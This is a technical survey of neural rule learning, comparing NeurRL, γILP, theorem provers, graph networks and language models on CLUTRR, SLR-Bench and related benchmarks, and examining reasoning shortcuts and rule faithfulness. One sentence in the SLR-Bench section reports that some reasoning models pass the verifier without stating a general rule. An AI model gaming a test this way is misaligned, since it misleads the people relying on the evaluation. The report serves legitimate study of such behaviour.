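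Because of the softmax, the fact that pattern i "occurs" in region j means that it is the most common pattern there. For example, if seven of the ten subsequences in a region belong to pattern 2 and three belong to pattern 1, pattern 2 gets a value of 0.98 and pattern 1 gets 0.02, although both are present.

Finally, a rule network learns which facts to combine. Each node gives its inputs weights that add up to 1, computes their weighted sum s, and outputs 2s − 1, or 0 if that is negative. With two facts weighted 0.5 each, the output is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise, which is an exact "and". With more facts the "and" is looser, so four equally weighted facts give 0.5 when one is false. A last layer combines the nodes' outputs with a soft "or".

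Gao and colleagues train the autoencoder first, then train it together with the rest of the model, minimising the sum of the reconstruction, clustering and classification errors. Without the first step, the accuracy of the extracted rules fell from 0.76 to 0.43 on one dataset and from 0.82 to 0.64 on another.

To print rules, NeurRL multiplies the weight matrices of its layers and lists the facts whose weights exceed a threshold. It learned this rule from electrocardiograms:

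```
positive :- pattern2(X), region1(X), pattern1(Y), region2(Y).
```

A person can see from the matching parts of the trace that pattern2 is a fall and pattern1 is a rise. The rule then means that a trace is probably positive if it falls between points 15 and 25 and rises between points 30 and 40. Of the traces that fit this description, 83% are positive, and the rule covers 89% of all positive traces.

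### How accurate the rules are

Gao and colleagues tested NeurRL on 13 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series. For some of these datasets, the table compares NeurRL's extracted rules and its full network with two other methods: SSSL, which searches for short, distinctive shapes, and a bag-of-words method, which represents each series by the patterns it contains.

| Dataset | Bag of words | SSSL | NeurRL's rules | NeurRL's network |
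|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.620 | 0.792 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| ECG | 0.955 | 0.793 | 0.820 | 0.880 |
| Gun point | 0.925 | 0.824 | 0.760 | 0.873 |
| Trace | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.905 |
| Mean of all 13 | 0.801 | 0.859 | 0.842 | 0.891 |

The network had the highest accuracy on seven of the 13 datasets. The rules were less accurate than the network on 12 datasets and more accurate than SSSL on only five, so using the readable rules loses most of the network's advantage.

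NeurRL's results may be weaker than they look, for two reasons. It picks which rules to keep by their precision on the test data, which favours rules that happen to suit those examples. It also treats a problem with many classes as one class against all the rest. On the dataset with 25 classes, its network scored 94.6% accuracy, but a system that always answered "no" would score 96% if the classes were equally common.

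Differentiable clustering mostly saved time. Gao and colleagues replaced it with ordinary k-means on five datasets, and k-means took roughly two to ten times as long. The rules became 1 to 8 percentage points less accurate on four of the datasets and more accurate on the fifth.

NeurRL can also tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, such as 1 from 0, if each image is first flattened into a single row of pixels. Its learned rules refer to small groups of pixels at fixed positions. One rule amounts to "if these spots are all dark, the digit is a 1", which would presumably fail if the digit moved slightly to the side.

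### γILP and pictures with several objects

*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) describes γILP, which treats each object in a picture as a constant. This lets a rule express that two objects have the same shape, which a rule about pixel positions can't do. An existing image network turns the objects into embeddings, and γILP clusters these while it learns the rules.

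Gao and colleagues tested γILP on ∂ILP's arithmetic tasks, with the numbers replaced by MNIST images. γILP learned complete rules for predecessor, odd, even and less-than without digit labels. It did not learn complete rules for multiples of 3 or 5, which need at least four and six variables respectively. GPT-5, a language model from 2025, found complete rules for all six tasks from the images, even when the relation names were hidden.

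γILP still depended partly on the labels. Someone had to know the digits to write down which image was the successor of which, and the method used ten clusters because there are ten digits.

A harder test uses Kandinsky patterns, artificial pictures of coloured circles, squares and triangles. γILP receives no relations, only whether each picture is a positive example. It learns rules with placeholder predicates, such as positive :- p1(V, R). Each variable in these rules can only stand for objects from one cluster. A language model then receives objects from clusters V and R and suggests a name for p1.

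In the three tasks, "one-red" pictures contain a red object, "one-triangle" pictures contain a triangle, and "two-pair" pictures contain two pairs of matching shapes, one pair in the same colour and the other in different colours. The table gives the best accuracy from ten runs. RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995, received clusters made from the same kind of embeddings.

| Task | γILP | RIPPER | Image network alone |
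|---|---|---|---|
| One-red | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One-triangle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Two-pair | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The clusters seem to account for most of γILP's performance, since a thirty-year-old learning algorithm does about as well when given them. With a different image encoder, γILP's scores fell to 0.77, 0.77 and 0.64. The test sets were also tiny, with 30 pictures according to Gao and colleagues, although the reported score of 0.75 isn't possible with 30 pictures.

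For two-pair, γILP learned one rule whose clusters held triangles of different colours and another whose clusters held circles of different colours. After the language model had named the placeholders, the final rule was

```
positive :- same_shape_and_different_color(X, Y).
```

This rule covers every positive picture but also some negative ones, because it leaves out the second pair. Its name is also misleading, since the network only checks whether the picture contains an object from each of two clusters and never compares two shapes. The final rule also applies to squares, which appear in neither of the two original rules. It is a reasonable guess at what the task's designers intended, but the network doesn't compute it.

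### Right answers from wrong symbols

In a further experiment, Evans and Grefenstette stopped using the classifier's digit probabilities and had the system learn which images stood for which numbers. On the predecessor task, it learned to read every digit n as 9 − n. It read 4 as 5 and 3 as 6, for example, so it could use the successor relation to find predecessors. Its answers were right, but a person reading the rule would think it had learned the opposite relation.

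Researchers now call this a reasoning shortcut, when a model predicts the right labels but its symbols don't mean what their names suggest. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give an example in which a network reads two handwritten digits separately and a fixed, correct rule adds them. The training data contain only the digit images and their sums, for 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5.

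| Image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Shortcut | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The shortcut computes 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Both totals are right, so training does not correct it. Given a 2 and a 4, it would answer 7 instead of 6. There are ten ways to make 9 from two digits and six ways to make 5, so 60 readings fit the data, and 59 of them are shortcuts.

Two more examples remove all 59 shortcuts. The first, 5 + 5 = 10, forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. The second, 5 + 3 = 8, then forces it to read 3 and 2 correctly. Another remedy is to train on a second task with the same digits. With the original two examples, predicting the product as well as the sum cuts the 59 shortcuts to three. These remain because swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product, so Marconato and colleagues are not quite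 right when they write that only the intended reading is left.

Sometimes no amount of data will correct a network that confuses two concepts. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mixes up the two will still make the right decision in every scene. If someone reuses that network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could treat pedestrians as red lights and drive at them.

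### How common shortcuts are

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained three well-known systems that combine neural networks with fixed rules. One experiment again involved adding two digits, but the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and the digits in each pair were both even or both odd. All three systems had F1 scores between 85 and 99 out of 100 for the sums, but below 1 for the digits.

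Even with training on every pair, between 83% and 100% of the runs that learned to add well had found a shortcut, depending on the system. When Marconato and colleagues made the network read each image separately, none did. Pairs of identical digits then rule out shortcuts, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on all have different sums, and each sum determines how the network must read one digit. Reading images separately wouldn't prevent shortcuts for a rule that only tests whether two bits differ, since swapping 0 and 1 leaves every answer the same.

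On the task with 16 pairs, no single remedy was reliable. Labelling some digits and also encouraging the network to use all its symbols raised the digit score to 88 for one system and 99 for another, but only to 42 for the third.

One of the systems was also tested on real driving scenes, with 21 concepts such as "road clear" and four possible actions. Its F1 score was 71 for the actions and 39 for the concepts. Training it on concept labels raised the concept score to 61 but lowered the action score to 68.

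Much of the later work that Marconato and colleagues review tries to detect shortcuts rather than prevent them. A 2024 method trains several networks to solve the same task with different readings. If their outputs differ for pedestrians but match for green lights, a user knows to distrust the pedestrian concept. A 2026 method checks whether a set of constraints allows only the intended reading.

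### Reading a rule about clusters

These experiments all used fixed rules. NeurRL and γILP also learn their rules, which allows more shortcuts because a change in the rules can compensate for a change in the symbols. This happened in the system that read n as 9 − n. Marconato and colleagues expected the problem to extend to systems that learn both rules and symbols.

In these systems, a cluster such as pattern2 can have the wrong meaning only once someone names it. Marconato and colleagues point out that naming symbols after training works only if the symbols match the real concepts one to one. For example, a cluster that contains both 3s and 5s can't be correctly named after either digit.

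A rule about unnamed clusters still shows which clusters the prediction depends on and how they combine, and anyone can measure its precision and recall on new data. But whether a person can understand it depends on the clusters. The electrocardiogram rule makes sense because a fall and a rise are easy to see on a plot. RIPPER's first rule for the two-pair task is just as short and labels a picture positive if the picture contains nothing from clusters 0, 6 and 8. But Gao and colleagues could not work out from RIPPER's rules what a two-pair picture was, even when they looked at pictures of the clusters.

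The most direct check is to label some objects in each cluster and see whether the name fits. This takes far fewer labels than training a classifier, but it brings back some of the labelling that NeurRL and γILP were meant to avoid.

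## Comparison with recurrent networks, transformers and language models

When the symbols are given in advance, a rule learner and a sequence model can work from the same facts, which makes their reasoning easier to compare. The usual test is *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), a set of puzzles about family relations.

### Training on short puzzles and testing on long ones

A CLUTRR puzzle describes some of the relationships in a family, and the solver has to infer one that is left out. In one example, Brett is Frank's father, Boyd is Frank's brother and Jim is Boyd's son, and the question is how Brett is related to Jim. Following the three links from Brett to Jim shows that Brett is Jim's grandfather.

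To make a puzzle, the generator invents a family, picks the relationship to ask about and uses backward chaining to find a set of facts that prove it. Crowd workers turned small sets of facts into 6,016 short passages, which the generator joins into longer stories.

Training covers every way of combining two links, such as a brother's son being a nephew. A system that has learned these combinations can solve a puzzle of any length by applying them repeatedly. A system lacks systematic generalisation if it does well on short puzzles but badly on long ones.

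The long puzzles are hard for people too. Crowd workers with limited time solved over 70% of the puzzles with two or three links, but only 40% to 50% of those with four to six. Trained annotators with unlimited time solved them all.

In the first experiments, most models read the stories as text, while a graph attention network received the underlying facts as a labelled graph. The network gives each person a vector and updates it using the vectors of that person's relatives. Its accuracy on puzzles with two or three links was 1.00, compared with 0.67 for the best text model, which combined the early transformer BERT with an LSTM. But when the training and test stories used the same passages, the text models were competitive with the graph network. Most of the gap therefore came from reading unfamiliar sentences rather than from combining relationships.

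The graph network was also brittle. When Sinha and colleagues added true but unnecessary facts that created a second route between people, its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.24. Training on puzzles with such facts raised it to 0.98.

### The 2020 experiment with conditional theorem provers

Minervini and colleagues used CLUTRR to test their conditional theorem provers (CTPs), which generate a few rules for each goal. They gave every model labelled graphs instead of stories. Each link had one of nine labels, such as "child", "sibling" or "un" (for uncle or aunt), and the models had to choose the label for the missing relationship. The sequence models received the same graphs as lists of triples, such as (Beth, child, Morty).

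They trained the models on puzzles with two or three links, then on puzzles with two to four. The test puzzles had up to ten links. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds and tuned the baselines twice, once for puzzles with three links and once for puzzles with nine. The baselines included a greedy NTP, two graph networks, three recurrent networks (a plain one, an LSTM and the similar GRU), two convolutional networks and a network of attention heads like those in a transformer.

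Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, list many of the accuracies after training on two to four links:

| Model | 5 links | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTP, linear | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| CTP, attention | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| CTP, memory | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
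| Greedy NTP | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| GRU | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Plain recurrent network | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Graph attention network | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

All three CTPs stayed accurate on puzzles more than twice as long as any in training. They also learned rules that are easy to check, such as that a child's child is a grandchild, a partner's child is one's own child, and a partner's parent is an in-law. The memory version, which Minervini and colleagues designed to be easier to read, was the least accurate of the three, though the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

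Imitating backward chaining wasn't enough by itself. The greedy NTP also proves its answers with rules, but the LSTM beat it at every length.

Minervini and colleagues found the LSTM surprisingly accurate. After training on two and three links, it was worse than the linear CTP on nine-link puzzles at a significance level of 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for every other baseline. The weaker significance level doesn't mean that the LSTM came close, because it can also reflect more variation between runs. In the table, the LSTM gets 22% of the ten-link puzzles wrong, and the linear CTP 5%. Minervini and colleagues also write that GRUs didn't share the LSTM's success, but here the GRU is only about three points behind it.

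Some decline is inevitable because longer puzzles offer more chances for mistakes. A five-link puzzle takes four combining steps and a ten-link puzzle takes nine. If the LSTM had the same error rate per step on both, its score of 0.98 on five links would imply about 0.96 on ten. It scored 0.78, so its error rate per step must have been higher on the longer puzzles. For the linear CTP, the same calculation gives 0.98 on ten links, and the model scored 0.95.

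The CTP's lead may depend on the set-up, since the eight-module CTP that Morris and colleagues tested later averaged only 78% on ten-link puzzles.

### Graph networks catch up

By 2024, a network without readable rules could match the rule learners. Khalid and Schockaert call it the epistemic graph neural network, or EpiGNN. To answer a question about Rick, it gives everyone else a vector of probabilities for how Rick might be related to them. At first, everyone's vector treats all relations as equally likely, except Rick's own, which puts all its weight on "same person". Each known fact then passes on a message:

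```
message = sum over i and j of  f_i × r_j × a_ij
```

Here f_i is the probability that Rick has relation i to one person, and r_j is the weight on relation j in a fact that links this person to the next. The vector a_ij gives the likely results of combining the two relations. For example, suppose Rick is Beth's parent with probability 0.9 and her sibling with probability 0.1, and Beth is Morty's parent. If training has found the right values of a, the message about Morty is 0.9 for grandparent and 0.1 for uncle. When several messages concern the same person, the network multiplies them or takes their minimum, then rescales the result so that the probabilities add to 1. A relation therefore ends up with a low probability if any one message gives it a probability near 0.

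The vectors a_ij serve much the same purpose as chain rules, but they are harder to read because they combine abstract relations that the network learns, rather than familiar ones like "parent".

The better version of EpiGNN scored 0.98 on ten-link puzzles, while two newer rule learners, R5 and NCRL, scored 0.98 and 0.97. EpiGNN also had at least a hundred times fewer parameters than the rule learners in the comparison. Its accuracy depended heavily on its structure, falling from an average of 0.99 to 0.36 when its vectors no longer had to be probabilities. These results suggest that the CTP beat the older networks because it combined relations in a suitable way, not because a person could read its rules.

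The order of the steps also affects accuracy. A network that always works from one end of a chain may have to derive an intermediate relation it never saw in training, such as "great-cousin", even if starting from the other end would avoid it. EpiGNN therefore works from both ends. When it worked only forward, its accuracy on ten-link puzzles fell to 0.82. A backward chainer can in principle try every order, but this takes more computation.

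The CTP's advantage over older graph networks didn't carry over to Graphlog, another test of relational reasoning. On the five hard sets of rules that Khalid and Schockaert used, the CTP scored between 0.51 and 0.58. It beat a graph attention network on only one set, by 0.001. EpiGNN scored between 0.61 and 0.91, although R5 and NCRL usually scored higher.

Some problems don't suit rules of this kind. If one region on a map overlaps a second, and the second overlaps a third, the first and third may overlap, lie apart or sit one inside the other. A definite clause has a single conclusion, so it can't express "one of these must be true". Finding the answer may also require combining clues along several routes. On a test of such problems, EpiGNN was 96% accurate on average and 80% on the hardest puzzles. Khalid and Schockaert entered zero for the CTP and R5 on puzzles with five or more links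 because these systems took more than 30 minutes, so those zeros don't measure accuracy.

Forward rule learners have also fallen behind on predicting missing facts about people and things that weren't in the training data. In tests on four datasets drawn from FB15k-237, each system ranked the right answer against 50 false ones. Neural-LP and DRUM put the right answer in the top ten 53% to 59% of the time, while EpiGNN did so 92% to 96% of the time.

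### Language models that read the stories

Language models usually receive CLUTRR as text, without special training on family puzzles. *Reason Popper-ly* (Chen and Ma, 2026) tested five language models in July 2026 on stories with two to ten links. The models wrote out their reasoning and then chose one of 21 relations.

Chen and Ma also tested two ways of adding rules. In the first, the model only extracted the facts from the story, and a program then combined them using a table of rules, such as "a father's sister is an aunt". In the second, the model did the reasoning, but a program checked each step against the same rules and corrected any errors before the model continued. The results table shows accuracy in percent.

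| Model | Alone, 2–3 links | Alone, 8–10 links | Extraction only, 8–10 links | Corrected steps, 8–10 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.2 | 59.9 | 69.5 | 75.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8 | 56.9 | 66.8 | 71.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (4B) | 57.0 | 19.1 | 46.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 65.9 | 14.4 | 42.2 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 39.5 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 42.5 |

GPT-5.4's 59.9% and the CTP's 95% are not directly comparable, because the CTP trained on thousands of similar puzzles, received the facts as a graph and had fewer labels to choose from. Even when a program combined the relations exactly, GPT-5.4 got 30% of the long puzzles wrong, mostly because it had extracted the facts from the text incorrectly.

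GPT-5.4 scores lower on long puzzles, but unlike the LSTM of 2020, it doesn't seem to get worse at each step as the chain gets longer. If it made mistakes at a constant rate, then based on its score on short puzzles, it would score between about 54% and 66% on long ones, depending on whether the mistakes came from combining relations or from reading individual facts. Its actual score is in the middle of that range.

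Correcting the steps helped every model, but part of the gain may come from a second attempt at the reasoning, which the models working alone didn't get. The experiment is also weak evidence for rule learning. Popper, the discrete learner, learned table entries from the models' own reasoning on two-link puzzles, but Chen and Ma then compared these entries with the correct table and added any that were missing.

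### Language models that write rules

Given facts and labelled examples, a language model can also do the rule learner's job by writing a Prolog rule, which a program can then test. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, SLR-Bench. In each task, the model reads descriptions of trains and must write a rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound ones. The tasks have 20 levels of difficulty, with longer rules and more trains at the higher levels.

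The best scores on the 2025 leaderboard came from two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5:

| Model, 2025 or earlier | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Cost of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99% | 93% | 74% | 45% | $207 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 90% | 72% | 46% | $103 |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 29% | 2% | 0% | $20 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 70% | 7% | 0% | 0% | $0.14 |

GPT-4o's rules were always valid Prolog, so its errors came from choosing the wrong rule rather than from faulty syntax. These scores are too old to show what current models can do. They may also overstate how well models induce rules, because *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found that some reasoning models' answers pass the test without stating a general rule.

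Training on SLR-Bench raised Llama 3.1's score on another benchmark, CLUTRR, from 25.5% to 32.1%, which is still low.

Neither CLUTRR nor SLR-Bench is necessarily a good guide to real rule discovery. *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) tests models on finding ordered lists of text replacements, a task modelled on how linguists work out the sound changes between an old language and its descendants. Scores on this task predicted success with real sound changes better than scores on other inductive reasoning benchmarks, including these two. Even GPT-5 and an open model, gpt-oss-120b, solved fewer than 5% of the hard problems with long lists.

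The most direct comparison with Popper is *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, November 2026), which replaces the solver that proposes Popper's programs with a language model. The model suggests three programs at a time. Prolog tests them on the examples, and the model then receives feedback on what went wrong.

On 30 standard tasks without wrong labels, all the systems found a program that fitted every example:

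| System | Tasks solved | Average rounds | Average time | Average rounds with renamed predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 100% | 6.8 | 82 s | – |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 1.7 | 334 s | 2.6 |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 1.5 | 398 s | 2.5 |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 100% | 1.4 | 1,632 s | 1.9 |

The language models usually succeeded in the first round. They also received less help than Popper, which was given limits on program size and the number of variables. But Popper was at least four times faster on average. It was slower on some tasks, including one that took it 1,186 seconds and 10 revisions, while the language models needed only one or two rounds.

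Predicate names like "parent" can reveal the answer to a language model, so Benterki and colleagues ran every task again with meaningless names. The models still solved every task but took more rounds. In one game-scoring task, the total number of heads and conditions in Gemini's program grew from 8 to 18. Renaming doesn't rule out memorisation, because the tasks come from a public collection and keep the same structure.

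The perfect scores only mean that the programs fit the given examples. On a task about analysing computer programs, which had no negative examples, Gemini wrote the textbook rules, while Popper found a program that relied on coincidences in the data and would fail on larger cases. GPT 5.4 Pro simplified a correct rule into an incorrect one that still fit the examples. Popper could already solve all 30 tasks, so these tasks can't show whether a language model can solve tasks that Popper can't.

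Differentiable provers now have to compete with language models that write programs, because people can also read, run and inspect those programs. ALBI's comparison covers only clean data and doesn't include a differentiable learner, so it remains unclear which approach would do better with noisy labels.

### Backward chaining inside a transformer

Researchers can also train an ordinary sequence model and then try to work out how it reasons. Brinkmann and colleagues did this in a 2024 study and found something very close to backward chaining. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2025) describes that study's task and main result.

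The network was a small transformer with six layers. Its input was a shuffled list of the links in a tree with 16 nodes, together with the root and one leaf. It had to output the path from the root down to the leaf. In one example the root is 4, the leaf is 9, and these are some of the links:

```
8 → 2    4 → 8    2 → 5    4 → 13    8 → 11    5 → 9
```

Going down from 4, the path could continue to 8 or 13, and nothing nearby shows which is right. Going up from 9 involves no choices because each node has only one parent, so the path goes through 5, 2 and 8 to 4. The transformer had learned to go up, climbing about one level per layer before writing its first step, even though it had to write the path from the top down. With only six layers, it couldn't climb a deep tree this way, so it followed several sections of the path in parallel and then joined them.

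A logic program could solve the same task with a recursive rule that defines a path as a link followed by another path. Nobody gave the transformer this rule or an instruction to start from the goal. But the task involves only one relation, and the input lists every link. The network therefore had to learn a search procedure, whereas a rule learner also has to learn how different relations combine.

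Maltoni and Ferrara trained small transformers on this task and on a simpler one. In the simpler task, the transformer receives five rules, such as A → B and B → C, and must determine whether another rule, such as A → E, follows from them. There are about 469 billion possible examples, far too many to memorise.

A two-layer network learned this task when its training answers included the intermediate steps. Much of its reasoning used an induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current symbol and retrieves whatever came after it. If the network has just written B, it can look back to B → C and continue with C. This is forward chaining, probably because the training answers listed the steps in that order.

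Without intermediate steps in training, the networks failed to learn either task properly, except where they could exploit accidental patterns in the data. Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that, in the tree task, the steps helped by letting the network learn easier parts of the problem before harder ones.

There is also some theory about why training finds such procedures. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, studied a transformer with a single layer that writes down each node as it climbs the tree. The network represents each link by two vectors, one for the parent and one for the child. At every step it compares the current node with the child in each link, giving a score of α to a match and 0 to anything else. A softmax turns the scores into weights:

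```
weight on the matching link = exp(α) / (exp(α) + number of other items)
```

A tree with 16 nodes has 15 links, and the input contains two more items, so the first step has 16 items besides the right link. The right link gets 90% of the weight if α is 5 and 99.9% if α is 10. The network then copies the parent from that link and repeats the process. This is similar to soft unification, except that a high α makes the match almost exact.

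Yang and colleagues (not the group that developed Neural-LP) prove that gradient descent reaches a solution of this kind, and that the solution also works on new trees. To write the path from the root down, the network needs two attention heads. One finds the next node, and the other tracks whether the network is still climbing towards the root or has reached it and should turn round. The proofs apply to a simplified network with some weights fixed, so they don't show that a language model trained on ordinary text would learn the same procedure.

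Maltoni and Ferrara point out that a small transformer's ability to learn a procedure doesn't show that large language models use it. They examined their network's attention patterns and decoded its internal vectors, but didn't alter them to see whether the answers changed as predicted.

Other researchers have examined language models with billions of parameters, though usually on problems that need only one or two rules, and the models often get just 70% to 80% of these right. Maltoni and Ferrara say that such studies can identify broad stages of reasoning but often can't rule out that the model is using a sophisticated statistical shortcut. Obtaining a CTP's rules takes far less work than inspecting a transformer, but inspection can be applied to models people already use, without first replacing them with a prover.

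## Whether the extracted rules match the model's predictions

A model can print a true rule without using it to make predictions. For example, two students checked DRUM's rules for mistakes by judging whether each rule was true of families. They would have given the same answers if DRUM had reached its predictions some other way. Anyone who wants to check a model by reading its rules also needs to know that the rules match the model's predictions.

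### Sound, complete and faithful rules

Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, define agreement by giving a model and its extracted rules the same facts and comparing what each adds:

```
sound:     the model predicts everything the rules derive
complete:  the rules derive everything the model predicts
faithful:  both
```

The rules are applied for one round of forward chaining, and the condition has to hold for every possible set of facts, so agreement on one test set isn't enough. The predictions don't have to be true. (In ILP, "complete" instead means that a program covers all the positive examples.) Soundness alone is easy, since an empty list of rules is sound for every model.

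Wang and colleagues give a medical example. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model predicts that Alice has flu. Suppose the extracted rules include

```
diagnose(X, Y) :- has_symptom(X, Z), indicative_of(Z, Y).
```

This rule is unsound because it also implies that Alice has tuberculosis, which the model doesn't predict. A rule that also required contact with someone who has the disease would explain the flu diagnosis without implying tuberculosis.

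### Why counting causes a mismatch

Neural-LP and DRUM count the paths that support a prediction, whereas an ordinary logical rule holds if there is at least one. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small DRUM model that follows a "contact" link and then a "diagnose" link, each with a weight of 1. Alice's score for flu is the number of flu patients she has met. The model predicts flu if the score is above 1.5, so she must have met at least two.

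| Flu patients Alice has met | Score | Model predicts flu | Ordinary rule derives flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The ordinary rule in the last column is

```
diagnose(X, Y) :- contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, Y).
```

The rule's confidence is 1 × 1 = 1. DRUM prints each rule whose confidence is above a threshold the user chooses. If the threshold is below 1, DRUM prints this rule, which is unsound because it diagnoses flu after a single contact. If the threshold is 1 or more, DRUM prints nothing, so the diagnosis after two contacts has no explanation.

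Repeating the two conditions with a new variable doesn't help, because both variables can stand for Bob. In fact, no set of ordinary rules is faithful to this model. Suppose Alice has met two flu patients, Bob and Carol, and some rules correctly derive that she has flu. Now replace Carol's name with Bob's throughout the data. The rules only check that certain facts are present, and every fact they used about Carol is now a fact about Bob, so they still derive flu. But Alice has now met only one patient, and the model predicts nothing. (This assumes that the rules don't mention Carol by name, but one can always choose a patient they don't mention.)

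*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) used this argument to prove that some Neural-LP models have no faithful set of ordinary rules. Wang and colleagues proved the same for DRUM.

Both papers also prove that the extracted rules are sound if the extraction threshold is at least as high as the model's prediction threshold. A single match of such a rule pushes the score over the prediction threshold, and nothing can lower the score again because no weight is negative. A lower extraction threshold doesn't guarantee soundness.

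Scores from different rules can also add up. Suppose a model gives the symptom rule and the contact rule a confidence of 0.4 each, and predicts any diagnosis that scores above 0.5. Alice's fever adds 0.4 to both flu and tuberculosis, and Bob's flu adds another 0.4 to flu. The model therefore predicts flu, with a score of 0.8, but not tuberculosis. If the extraction threshold is 0.5, neither rule is printed.

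### How many predictions the rules explain

Tena Cucala and colleagues measured how many of Neural-LP's predictions the extracted rules could derive on 12 datasets from Freebase, WordNet and NELL, a collection of facts that a program gathered from the web. They set the extraction threshold equal to the prediction threshold, the lowest setting that guarantees soundness. On the Freebase and NELL datasets, the rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that Neural-LP predicted. On the WordNet datasets, they typically derived 5% to 30%.

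The extracted rules can differ from the model's predictions partly because rule confidences shrink quickly. For a rule with three conditions, Neural-LP multiplies seven weights, which are typically below 0.5. Seven weights of 0.5 give a confidence of about 0.008, so few rules pass a threshold of 0.01. The model's score for a prediction can still pass that threshold by adding up many weak matches.

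On the same 12 datasets, Wang and colleagues found that DRUM's rules derived less than 7% of its predictions at every threshold they tried, and sometimes none. A reader who accepts only rules guaranteed to be sound would therefore have no explanation for the rest. Lowering the extraction threshold would produce more rules, but some of them might derive facts that DRUM does not predict.

In their noise experiments, Cornelio and Thost scored Neural-LP on the facts derived from its printed rules. Given the results above, its low H-scores may partly reflect poor rule extraction rather than poor learning.

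### Models that don't count

Tena Cucala and colleagues fixed Neural-LP by replacing its sums with maximums. In the resulting model, max-Neural-LP, Alice's score doesn't change if she meets a second flu patient. They prove that the rules extracted from max-Neural-LP are faithful to its predictions if the extraction and prediction thresholds are equal.

The repair did not reduce accuracy. Max-Neural-LP had a higher F1 score than Neural-LP on 11 of the 12 datasets, mostly by a small margin. The largest gap was on one of the NELL datasets, where Max-Neural-LP scored 60.7 and Neural-LP scored 12.3, probably because Neural-LP had a bad training run. Wang and colleagues later measured 69.0 for Neural-LP on the same dataset, though with a different set-up.

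They also tested two simpler versions of DRUM. MMDRUM uses maximums throughout, and its rules are faithful in the same way as those of max-Neural-LP. SMDRUM uses maximums within each of DRUM's matrix products but still adds the products together. It can combine different kinds of evidence, such as Alice's fever and her contact with Bob, but it can't count repeated matches of one rule. SMDRUM also has a faithful set of rules, but extracting them can take exponential time.

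The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the four versions of each dataset except for Family, which has only one.

| Dataset | MMDRUM | SMDRUM | DRUM | Neural-LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 53 | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| NELL | 61 | 73 | 74 | 58 |
| WordNet | 57 | 61 | 67 | 23 |
| Family | 93 | 90 | 89 | 94 |

MMDRUM's low average on NELL comes from one version, on which it scored 31.9 and DRUM scored 85.4. On the other three versions, the two models scored within half a point of each other.

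The difference on WordNet is more consistent and comes mainly from precision. On one version, all of DRUM's positive predictions were correct, compared with 57% of MMDRUM's, while recall was 61% for DRUM and 67% for MMDRUM. So counting seems useful on some data, presumably because two ways of deriving a conclusion are better evidence than one. MMDRUM also can't learn a rule that places two conditions on the same pair, such as citizen_of(X, Y) :- born_in(X, Y), lives_in(X, Y).

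Another option is to keep DRUM and allow more expressive rules. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that extracts a faithful set of rules from any DRUM model by requiring some variables to stand for different things. For the flu model, it would print a rule equivalent to

```
diagnose(X, Y) :- contact(X, V), contact(X, W), V ≠ W,
                  diagnose(V, Y), diagnose(W, Y).
```

These rules can become extremely long. If the chain had a weight of 0.01 and the prediction threshold were 0.5, it would take 51 matches to pass it, so the rule would need 102 conditions and 1,275 inequalities. The algorithm also has to consider every combination of chains and counts, which is often impractical.

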